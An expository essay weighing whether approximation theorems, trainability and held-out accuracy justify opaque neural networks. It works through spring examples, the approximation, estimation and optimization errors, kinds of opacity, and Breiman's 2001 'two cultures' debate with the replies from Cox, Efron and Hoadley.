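# Whether approximation and trainability justify opaque models fitted to data

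## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

A data-fitted model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from fitting examples and not from knowledge of the subject. The best-known kind is the neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Most of the network's parameters are the weights in these sums. Scientists use neural networks to screen for anthrax spores, improve breast cancer diagnosis and monitor earthquakes under cities. A large language model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow how they turn an input into an output. A model whose workings nobody can follow in this way is called opaque, or a black box.

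People who defend opaque models often point out that networks can approximate almost any function and that gradient descent, a simple procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step, can train them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, makes a careful version of this defense. It presents the approximation theorem as the main theoretical result about networks, concedes that the theorem proves only that a large enough network exists, and adds that researchers know how to optimize networks and that networks have succeeded in many fields. It answers the "black box" complaint by arguing that the choice of input variables in ordinary linear regression is often just as unphysical and just as much a matter of trial and error. This comparison treats the two methods as equally open to the complaint, but it gives no reason to trust either.

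### The argument in premises

Written out, the defense runs as follows.

1. The family of models contains a function as close as anyone likes to the target, the true relation between inputs and outputs.
2. Gradient descent finds a member of the family that fits the training examples well.
3. That member also predicts held-out cases well, meaning cases that played no part in training.
4. A model that predicts held-out cases well enough for a task may serve in that task, whether or not anybody can explain it.

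So people may use the model without an explanation.

The claim about approximation is a proven theorem, but the proofs do not settle how well it applies to the world. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out that the theorem establishes only that an approximation exists, that it covers fixed functions on bounded regions, and that it assumes a stable target. They use these points to defend a much larger thesis, that general machine intelligence is impossible, but the three restrictions neither depend on that thesis nor support it.

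Whether gradient descent fits a particular model to the data can be checked by running it and measuring the error. Accuracy on held-out cases can also be measured, and it gives the argument most of its strength. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen held-out cases correctly. Then, with 95% confidence, its accuracy on all cases from that source is within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The calculation uses no information about the model's internal workings, so it works as well for a model with a billion parameters as for a rule of thumb, provided that nobody used the test cases to choose the model.

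Deciding that a model's accuracy makes it permissible to use is a value judgment. No theorem or test score can settle how much error is tolerable, who should bear it, or whether the people affected have a claim to reasons. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) traces the whole worry about black boxes to the human practice of justifying decisions. A person who is refused credit and asks why wants reasons, not only causes, and the demand for reasons grows with the stakes.

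If a model has passed a fair test, then evidently its family contained a good enough function and training found one. For that model and that source of cases, the approximation theorem and the general record of gradient descent add nothing to the evidence. They may still give people a reason to try the same method on the next problem. In practice, success has also reduced the need for explanation, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links to the fact that methods which scale well often keep improving with more data and computation.

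### Fitting one parameter

Take a spring. A load of 1 kilogram stretches it by 2 centimeters and a load of 2 kilograms by 4, which gives two training examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The model is y = wx, with the single parameter w. A loss function measures how far a prediction lies from the true value. Here it is the squared difference, and its average over the training examples is the mean squared error:

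L(w) = ½((w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²) = 2.5(w − 2)²

Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at the current w and moves w a little way downhill:

new w = w − step size × slope, where the slope is 5(w − 2)

If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −10 and the first step moves w to 1.0. The slope there is −5, so w moves to 1.5, then to 1.75, and on towards 2. Each step halves the remaining distance, and the loss falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625. With a step size of 0.5, the same procedure fails because w moves to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, and never settles.

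Training a network applies this rule to every parameter at once, usually with a slope computed from a small batch of examples. The one large difference is that the slope for any one weight depends on the current values of the other weights across the network, so each update changes the slopes used in the next. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe this as feedback in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*.

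We can test the spring model by hanging 1.5 kilograms on the spring and comparing the stretch with the predicted 3 centimeters. Generalization is accuracy on new cases like this one, drawn from the same source as the training data.

### Where a trained model's error comes from

Even a model that has trained well makes errors, and they have different origins. The standard way to separate them comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Write R(f) for the average loss of a function f over all the cases that the source can produce. The excess error of a trained model is the gap between its R and that of the best possible predictor, and it splits into three parts:

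excess error = (R(f_F) − R(f\*)) + (R(f_n) − R(f_F)) + (R(f_trained) − R(f_n))

Here f\* is the best predictor of any kind, f_F is the best one in the chosen family F, f_n is the member of F with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and f_trained is the predictor that training produces. The differences, in order, are the approximation, estimation and optimization errors. Bottou and Bousquet average each one over the possible training sets.

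| Error | Where it comes from | In the spring model | What lowers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximation | The family is too poor | The true curve bends, but every y = wx is straight | A larger family |
| Estimation | The examples are few or noisy | Somebody misreads 4 cm as 5 cm, and the best fit moves to w = 2.4 | More examples, or a smaller family |
| Optimization | Training stops short of the best fit | w is still at 1.5 after two steps | More computation |

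The parts interact. If loads of 1 and 2 kilograms are equally common in the misread example, a perfect fit to the faulty data, w = 2.4, has an excess error of 2.5 × 0.4² = 0.4. Gradient descent on the same data reaches w = 1.8 after two steps, where the excess error is only 0.1, so the unfinished fit is the better model. Bottou and Bousquet point out more generally that there is little sense in minimizing training loss with great accuracy, because it is only a stand-in for loss on new cases.

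Approximation theorems concern only the approximation error, and a successful training run shows only that the optimization error is small. Neither limits the estimation error, and using a bigger network, the usual way to exploit the theorems, ought to increase it. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works through this trade-off and notes that some networks in practical use have so many weights that, by this theory, learning should be impossible. Since these networks do learn, the classical bounds are too pessimistic for them, and theories of training are needed to explain why.

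Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives three conditions that must hold together: a good function must exist in the family, the algorithm must find one that does well on the training data, and the function it finds must keep working on unseen data. Proofs that cover all three together are rare. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, report that analyses of approximation and estimation often assume a perfect fit to the training data. Their complete guarantees are for networks with a special parallel structure, trained with a version of gradient descent that keeps the parameters within set limits.

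A held-out test measures the trained model's total error directly, so the three errors don't have to be worked out separately. But the test covers only one source of cases, and every R in the formula is an average over that same source. A 20-kilogram load may permanently bend the spring, while the model predicts a stretch of 40 centimeters. That prediction can be badly wrong even if all three errors are zero for loads up to 2 kilograms. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and those it is later used on. As Landgrebe and Smith note, excellent training and test results don't guarantee good performance after such a change.

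### Three things to explain

"Without an explanation" is ambiguous. The missing explanation could be of why training works, how the trained model computes its output, or why the world behaves as the model predicts.

For the spring, training works because the loss is a parabola with a single lowest point and the steps are small enough to approach it. The trained model multiplies the load by 2. A person who knows both facts still doesn't know why springs stretch in proportion to their load. The explanation lies in the forces between the atoms of the metal, and an engineer can also use it to predict when the proportion will break down. So a fully interpretable model can leave a person without an understanding of its subject, meaning a grasp of why something happens that lets them answer questions about changed conditions.

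Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. A proof that gradient descent converges does not explain why a model flagged a patient's scan, and a complete account of the model's arithmetic would not show that the pattern it relies on is related to the cause of the disease. The vocabulary makes the questions easier to confuse. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that "explanation" in machine learning refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading.

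### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

Søgaard also distinguishes kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it predicts a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters came about from the training data. To find the sources of each kind, he takes a small model that everybody regards as transparent, such as a short decision tree, adds one typical property of networks, and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

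Most of the properties usually blamed for opacity are not enough to make a model opaque. A small decision tree is nonlinear but easy to follow, and the most common nonlinear function in networks resembles a simple tax schedule with a threshold. Continuous values and internal variables without a ready meaning are not enough either. But no one can follow a tree with millions of nested conditions, so Søgaard concludes that size is enough for inference-opacity. He also proposes, as a bold hypothesis without proof, that no small model is inference-opaque.

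Training-opacity instead comes from updating on a few examples at a time in random order. The order affects the result even in the spring model. Suppose the model is trained on the faulty data, (1, 2) and (2, 5), one example at a time, starting from w = 0 with step size 0.1. After one pass, w is 2.08 if the light load comes first and 2.0 if the heavy load does. Someone who sees only the data and the final w cannot tell how it arose. With millions of examples and no record of their order, nobody can reconstruct the history of each parameter, however few parameters there are.

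A large computation can still be easy to understand. Anyone can explain why a program that adds a million numbers returns its total, because a short description covers every step. Size makes a system hard to understand when no such description exists, as in Søgaard's example of a classifier that must weigh a great many words in a long film review. Unlike complexity, which depends only on the system, opacity is a relation between a system and a person, as Müller stresses, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to its programmer.

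That relation helps to distinguish opacity from secrecy. Rudin counts two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps proprietary. Her main example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Disclosure would remove this secrecy. Müller calls this kind of opacity shallow, because the institution could find out the reasons even though the affected person cannot. In standard opacity, the experts don't know the reasons either, and in what he calls deep opacity, they could not discover them with any amount of effort.

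Disclosing a model's details does little to address its complexity. An engineer could print every multiplication in a network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that such a low-level description is in a sense a perfect explanation, since it predicts everything the network will do, but that it is of no use for many open problems. Stein and Raidl similarly note that researchers can have the code, the data and every setting for a training run and still be unable to predict, even roughly, how it will go.

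Søgaard also asks what networks are opaque compared with, which bears on the values premise. He imagines a doctor who has come to associate sleep apnea with bushy eyebrows because all her past apnea patients happened to have them. She may be unaware of the habit, and nobody can inspect her reasoning step by step or replay her past experience. He argues that a network's computation is easier to access than a person's. This is a fair reply to anyone who would replace a model with an unaided human and call the result transparent, but it doesn't apply when the alternative is a model that people can read.

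### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides remedies for opacity into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else users can learn from it. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work out its output, and decomposable if each part makes sense separately. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under these headings, but uses "algorithmic transparency" for the mathematical route from input to output.

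An interpretable model is transparent because its form is restricted, for instance to a short list of rules or a sum of one-variable curves. A post hoc explanation describes an opaque model after it has been fitted, using a separate method, often a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation is close to a proof. Nobody would need the original model if the imitation matched it everywhere, and an imitation that doesn't match is wrong somewhere, though users may not know where.

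A model that closely imitates another model's predictions can still give a misleading explanation of them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation that relies on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the original model arrives at them differently. Anyone who relies on such an explanation has to check both the imitation and the original.

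## What the approximation theorems of 1885 to 1993 prove

The first premise of the defense, that the family of models contains a function close to the target, rests on mathematics older than neural networks. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass, then aged 70, proved it for polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3 − 2x + 5x². Pinkus (2005), in *Density in Approximation Theory*, gives the theorem in its modern form. Take any continuous function f on a finite interval from a to b, and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. Then there is a polynomial p with

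|f(x) − p(x)| < ε for every x from a to b.

A continuous function has no jumps, but it may have corners. In 1861 Weierstrass gave an example so jagged that it has no slope at any point, and the theorem covers even such functions.

Sergei Bernstein later found a way to construct the polynomial. On the interval from 0 to 1, the value of his degree-n polynomial at x is the average of f(s), where s is the share of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. As n grows, s settles near x, so the average settles near f(x). A close approximation can require a high degree. For f(x) = |x − ½|, which has a corner at ½, the polynomial of degree 100 is still off by 0.04 there, and halving that error takes a degree of about 400.

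### The network theorems

The network theorems of 1989 concern networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network with d inputs and N hidden units computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + θ_N)

where each w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, σ is the fixed nonlinear function of the units, and the α, w and θ are the parameters. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed σ to be any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. The target may be any continuous function of d inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. For every ε > 0 there is then a network G that stays within ε of the target at every point of that cube. The theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

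Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently proved a similar theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Their σ may have jumps but must never decrease. For continuous targets, they obtained the same closeness at every point of any closed and bounded region. They also covered measurable functions, which include practically every function used in applications, even those with jumps. The guarantee for these is weaker. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, some network differs from the target by more than ε with probability less than ε. A network that meets this guarantee under one distribution can be far off under another, because its errors may be of any size on inputs that were rare under the first. Cybenko noticed the same limit for classifiers. A network can make the misclassified region as small as desired, but the theorem does not control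 where that region lies.

*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) reports that Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, if its activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Polynomial activation functions fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If σ has degree 3, for example, the output never has a degree above 3. The theorem covers the ReLU, max(0, z), which is common in modern networks.

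Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a way to spread positive and negative weight over the cube, not zero everywhere, under which every possible unit averages to zero. Cybenko shows that no such weighting exists. The proof establishes that an approximating network exists, but it does not construct one or show how large it must be.

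### Building a staircase

Sutherland proves the single-input case by building the network. Let g be a target function on the interval from 0 to 1 with steepness at most M, so moving x by a distance h changes g(x) by at most Mh. Each unit is a step that outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 at or above it.

1. Cut the interval into cells of width ε/M, with the last one shorter if necessary. This takes M/ε cells, rounded up.
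2. Give each cell one step unit, with its threshold at the cell's left end.
3. Set the height of the first step to g(0). Set the height of each later step to the change in g since the previous threshold.

Within each cell, the network's output is constant because the heights add up to the target's value at the left end. Any x in the cell lies at most ε/M from that end, and the target changes by at most M × ε/M = ε over this distance, so the error never exceeds ε.

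The spring from the earlier example stretches 2 centimeters per kilogram, with loads from 0 to 2 kilograms. Here M is 2, and a tolerance of 0.1 centimeters requires cells of 0.05 kilograms, so the staircase has 40 steps. At 1.02 kilograms the staircase gives 2.00 centimeters, while the true stretch is 2.04. At 3 kilograms, outside the interval, the staircase stays at its last level of 3.9 centimeters, while the spring stretches 6. The model y = 2x has one parameter and is exact at both loads.

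Building the staircase also requires knowing the target's values at 40 chosen loads, because those values set its heights. A learner has only the examples available, and some of those may be wrong.

### The cost of many inputs

With two inputs the cells become squares, and with three, cubes. Ten cells on each axis make 100 squares or 1,000 cubes, and with ten inputs they make 10¹⁰ cells, or ten billion. A gray image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which makes 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. It affects the data as well as the network, since even one example per cell would require ten billion examples for ten inputs.

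Sutherland notes that exponential growth is necessary for approximating arbitrary continuous functions, so a cleverer construction can't remove the problem in general. Intuitively, such a function may have an unrelated bump or dip in every cell, and a small network has too few parameters to represent them all.

Hornik and colleagues wrote that their own results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. Cybenko, discussing his, suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Sutherland gives the extreme example of a network that closely approximates the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and notes that some gigantic decision tree does the same. The theorems imply that both exist but do not show how to build either.

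### Barron's bound

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that a restricted class of targets escapes this growth. The restriction limits how much the target oscillates. Fourier analysis writes a function as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Multiply the size of each wave by its frequency and add up the results:

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

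Here ω is the frequency and f̂(ω) the size of the wave at that frequency. Barron's class consists of the functions for which C is finite. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, and for every N, some network with N units has

average squared error ≤ (2rC)² / N.

The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the formula. The proof shows that a target in this class is an average over an infinite population of units. The average of N units drawn at random from that population approximates the target with a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/N, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

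Barron also proved that methods with fixed building blocks do worse on this class. If someone chooses N functions in advance, such as the powers in a polynomial, and adjusts only their coefficients, the worst-case squared error can't shrink faster than (1/N)^(2/d). With ten inputs (d = 10), cutting the squared error to a tenth takes ten times as many units under Barron's bound, but about 100,000 times as many fixed terms. Combinations of sine waves with adjustable frequencies achieve the same rate as networks, so this advantage over polynomials isn't unique to networks.

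The bound's usefulness depends on C. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d. With ten inputs and r = 3, the bound is then 360/N, so 36,000 units are enough for an average squared error of 0.01. For some other functions, C grows exponentially with d, so the bound doesn't escape the curse of dimensionality. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory, also stresses this limitation. Barron acknowledged it and listed many families of functions with a moderate C. For example, if a function varies along only one direction, its C doesn't depend on d. But people who fit networks to medical scans don't know C for the true relation between scan and disease, so they can't use the bound to confirm that a particular network is large enough.

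Barron also showed that when a network is fitted to m training examples, its total error is at most of the order of C²/N + (Nd/m) log m. Adding units shrinks the first term, the approximation error, and enlarges the second, the estimation error. The bound assumes a suitably good fit to the data. Barron wrote that he had avoided the curse of dimensionality for accuracy but not for computation, since he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for his class of functions in a reasonable time.

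### Finding the parameters

*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that training even one unit is NP-hard. The unit predicts max(0, w·x), and the problem is to find the weights w with the lowest mean squared error on a given set of examples. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Coming within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible error is also NP-hard.

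The difficulty comes from the corner in the ReLU. Each example falls either on its flat side, where the prediction is zero, or on its sloped side. If we know which side each example is on, finding w is little harder than ordinary linear regression, but the number of possible ways to divide the examples can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If a perfect fit exists, the labels determine the division, because examples with positive labels must be on the sloped side and those with zero labels on the flat side. Linear programming then finds w quickly. With two or more units, the labels no longer determine how much each unit contributed, and Goel and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

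These worst-case results imply that every fast algorithm fails on some data sets, but those data sets may be nothing like the photographs or speech on which gradient descent often succeeds. The results also fix the number of units in advance, and a perfect fit becomes easy with enough units. Hornik and colleagues proved that N step units can reproduce any N distinct examples exactly. Their proof orders the examples along a suitable direction and adds one step for each. This requires no search and works for any labels, including random ones.

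### Between the data points

A perfect fit does not determine what the model predicts elsewhere. Compare two functions for the spring:

f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2x + sin(πx)

The sine term is zero at every whole number, so f and g both pass through the training examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and would agree on any further examples at whole kilograms. At 1.5 kilograms, f gives 3 centimeters and g gives 2. Both functions are continuous, so the theorems prove that networks can approximate either one as closely as desired. A network with three step units can also pass through both training examples and any value chosen for 1.5 kilograms. Testing the spring at random loads would show that g is wrong, but testing it only at whole kilograms would not.

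Something other than the data must therefore favor f. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no such preference is better than every other in all circumstances. In a simple version, the inputs come from a finite list, each has the label 0 or 1, and the training labels contain no errors. If we average over all possible labelings with equal weight, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen inputs right.

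The proof is by counting. Three yes/no inputs make eight cases. If a method trains on five of them, three remain, and there are eight equally weighted ways to label those three. Whatever the method predicts, it gets all three right under one labeling, two right under three labelings, one right under three, and none right under one. The average is 1.5 out of 3. The same holds for every set of training labels, so a method that always predicts the opposite of a sensible one does just as well on average.

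The result depends entirely on weighting all labelings equally, which is a strange way to model the world. With 30 yes/no inputs, a labeling consists of about a billion labels, and almost all labelings have no pattern and are ones nobody tries to learn. *Approximation is expensive* interprets the theorem as showing that learning requires assumptions, and argues that a method can learn efficiently if its targets are simple in a way that suits it. On this reading, a network's success on held-out cases is evidence that its inductive bias suits that source of data. Universality can't explain this success, because it doesn't affect which function training selects.

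Sutherland derives a related limit without averaging over labelings. A universal family of classifiers can reproduce any labeling of any finite set of points, so by a standard result of learning theory, no fixed number of examples guarantees a nearly best classifier for every source of data. Limiting the number of units and the size of the weights can restore such a guarantee, but then the family is no longer universal. The networks that people actually use are not universal either, because each has a fixed number of units and only the endless series of ever larger networks is universal. Sutherland adds that a method which moves through the series as it gets more data may still learn, but the number of examples it needs will depend on the target.

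### What universality does establish

Many other families are universal too. In 1937 Marshall Stone generalized Weierstrass's theorem from polynomials to any family of continuous functions on a closed and bounded region that meets these conditions:

- Sums, products and constant multiples of members are also members.
- For any two points, some member takes different values at them.
- At every point, some member is not zero.

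Polynomials meet these conditions. So do sums of exponentials, since the product of two exponentials is another exponential. Such a sum is itself a network with exponential units. Lookup tables with fine enough cells are universal by the staircase argument. Many kernel methods, which predict a new case from its similarity to the training examples, are also universal. Sutherland remarks that people rarely proclaim that decision trees can do anything, though this is just as true of them as of networks.

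Universality is as much a reason to recommend a huge table or a decision tree as it is to recommend a network, although a tree that has to match a complicated target may become as opaque as a network.

Defenders can reply that universality was meant to answer only one objection, that the family of models is too limited to contain a good one. This was once a serious objection to networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simple perceptron, an early network without a trainable hidden layer, could represent only a narrow class of functions. Hornik and colleagues began from that result and asked whether the later successes of networks with hidden layers might be flukes.

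The objection still applies to some interpretable models. For example, a sum of one-variable curves, u(x₁) + v(x₂), cannot closely approximate the product x₁x₂, which could describe two drugs that are harmful only in combination. If we add a function's values at the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0) of the unit square and subtract its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), we get 0 for any such sum and 1 for the product. The errors at the four corners must account for this difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, whatever the curves and however many examples there are. Large enough networks and decision trees can approximate the product as closely as desired.

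Defenders of opaque models can use the theorems to diagnose failures. Hornik and colleagues argue that when a network fails, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. An engineer can check for these causes without wondering whether networks in general are unsuited to the problem.

Hornik and colleagues went further and concluded that the successes of networks reflected their universal approximation capabilities and were not flukes. That inference is weak, because polynomials have the same capability and no comparable record with images or speech. A better explanation would have to show that networks can represent the functions people care about with few units, and that training finds those representations. Mathematicians have since constructed functions, such as some sawtooth curves, that networks with many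 layers can represent with exponentially fewer units than networks with one hidden layer. As *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out, most of these examples are too specialized to settle what happens with real data, and in some cases training fails to find the function even though the network can represent it.

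## Breiman's case for prediction in 2001 and the replies

A defense of opaque models can rest entirely on their success at prediction, without appealing to universality. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known version in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He had left academic probability theory for thirteen years of consulting before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980, and he thought his new colleagues were judging models by the wrong test.

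Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables x into a response y. Statisticians want to predict y for future values of x and to learn how nature connects the two. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture assume a form for the inside of the box, usually a simple equation plus random noise. They estimate its parameters, then check the model's fit with goodness-of-fit tests and plots of the residuals, the gaps between fitted and actual values. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on held-out cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modelers.

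Breiman's own preference came from consulting. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which it breaks. Spectra vary in length, which made standard statistical methods hard to apply. Breiman studied the hallmarks of chlorine, turned them into 1,500 yes/no questions that apply to a spectrum of any length, and fitted a decision tree to 25,000 compounds. On 5,000 held-out compounds, the tree was 95% accurate both for those with chlorine and for those without. A statistician friend had earlier responded to the decision tree method by asking, "What's the model for the data?"

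Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model's mechanism, and hold for nature only if the model resembles it. He thought the usual checks were too weak to establish that resemblance. In an artificial problem with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a linear model until he had made the true relation extremely nonlinear. He proposed checking more directly, by measuring how close the model's output for an input x is to nature's output for the same x.

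### Rashomon and Occam

Breiman used the name "Rashomon Effect" for cases where many different functions in a class have about the same minimum error. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same violent incident. Suppose a statistician wants the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. The three such equations that Breiman wrote out as an illustration use 14 different variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation.

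The effect also occurs in neural networks and decision trees. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree that was almost as accurate. This is a problem for anyone who values a transparent model as a description of nature, because a person can understand each of the three equations completely and still not know which variables matter. Later researchers have studied the whole collection of near-best models, now called the Rashomon set.

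Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a tree about court delays to a group of Colorado judges, and one of them immediately recognized the district that was "dragging their feet". But he gave trees only a B for prediction. He preferred the random forest, a collection of perhaps 100 trees, each made different by a random element in its construction. The forest predicts the class that gets the most votes from its trees.

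| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since hardly anyone could untangle the votes of 100 trees. He concluded from such comparisons that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and that simple, interpretable functions are not the most accurate predictors. He called this the Occam dilemma, and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. The table supports a narrower claim, because it compares forests with single trees from one standard method and not with the best possible interpretable model. Rudin has since denied that the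 dilemma holds in general.

### Getting information from a black box

Breiman thought that a person who chooses a random forest can still learn about nature. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. He argued that a transparent model that predicts badly is probably a clear description of something other than the real relation. An opaque model that predicts well has captured more of that relation, and people can probe the model to find out what it has captured.

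Breiman's main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 recorded variables. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard transparent method for yes/no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. The two methods also identified different variables as most important. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardized coefficients in the regression, but a regression on these two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that every patient survives.

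Breiman measured each variable's importance in the forest by shuffling its values among the patients that a given tree had not been trained on and recording how much the error rose. He repeated this for every tree and variable, and variables 12 and 17 stood out. A forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better. The two were highly correlated, so each could stand in for the other. This correlation also explained an earlier finding by Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron. They had repeated an analysis of these patients on 500 random resamples of the data, and none of the four variables originally selected was selected in more than 60% of the resamples. When two variables carry the same information, a selection procedure sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

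The example is small. The gap between 12.3% and 17.4% is about eight patients, and all the error rates come from repeatedly splitting the same 155 people. Breiman did not emphasize that his logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all 19 variables. He had used the forest to find a single-input model that anyone can read, and it was more accurate than the transparent model he had started with, though less accurate than the forest.

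### The replies of 2001

The journal printed the paper with comments from four statisticians. David Cox, who had invented one of the standard models that Breiman criticized, was the most opposed. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical black box may be best when the cases to predict closely resemble the data, as in flood forecasting. But much prediction concerns quite different conditions. Cox's examples were the future course of the British epidemic of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. The available data bear only indirectly on such questions, and he thought predictions about them become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Cox wanted a model to connect with background knowledge and have parameters with a clear meaning in the subject,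 and he did not treat predictive fit as the primary basis for choosing one.

Efron wrote that the paper looked, even on a second look, like an argument against scientific insight and in favor of black boxes with many knobs. He allowed that prediction is sometimes enough, as when the post office needs to read handwritten addresses, but said that most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favorable examples or spend less effort tuning the dull old method. That warning applies to Breiman's table, since he was testing a method he had developed.

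Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, agreed with Breiman about prediction but not about the Occam dilemma. The company's scorecards add up points for each of a customer's characteristics, much like a sum of one-variable curves. One of Hoadley's scorecards used 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on held-out data. It also outperformed a thinner, more traditional scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later. Clients could follow how such scores were calculated. But only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant, so the scorecard was poor evidence about any single factor. Hoadley added that a test sample usually represents the current population, not the future one, and that the company rebuilt some core models every 18 to 24 months.

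In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions under new conditions. He wrote that combining a simple model with subject knowledge is reasonable when the data cannot settle a question and somebody has to decide. This is a large concession, because it limits the test of predictive accuracy to cases like those in the data. But he objected to using only data models, and pointed to a book in which Cox and Nanny Wermuth analyzed four data sets without measuring predictive accuracy on any of them.

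He argued against Efron that science moves from simple models to complex ones, as when physicists accepted general relativity although its equations are much harder than Newton's. The analogy is weak because physicists can derive the equations of general relativity from a few principles and explain what each term means, which nobody can do for the votes of 100 trees. Breiman had a better answer to the point about causes, which was that people can't put much faith in the causal factors picked out by a model that hardly predicts better than calling everyone a survivor. That is a good reason to distrust such a model, though accurate prediction wouldn't establish that the factors in a model are causes.

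Breiman called Hoadley's interpretable scorecards an exception and told a story about a money management company that used large neural networks to predict stocks. He asked the company's analyst how he explained the networks to clients. The analyst said he fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the trees to the clients, adding, "Keeps them happy!" Breiman commented that interpretability was a secondary goal that could be finessed. The trees were the kind of post hoc explanation that Rudin would later criticize, and Breiman did not mention anyone checking whether they were faithful to the networks.

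### Is prediction the goal?

Vladimir Vapnik, whose support vector machines Breiman admired, gave a more theoretical basis for putting prediction first. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998), he distinguished imitating the source of the data from identifying it. A learner imitates the source by finding a function that predicts nearly as well as the best in its family. To identify the source, the learner must find a function close to the true one. The two spring functions from earlier, 2x and 2x + sin(πx), are equally good imitations if every load is a whole number of kilograms, but at most one identifies how the spring behaves.

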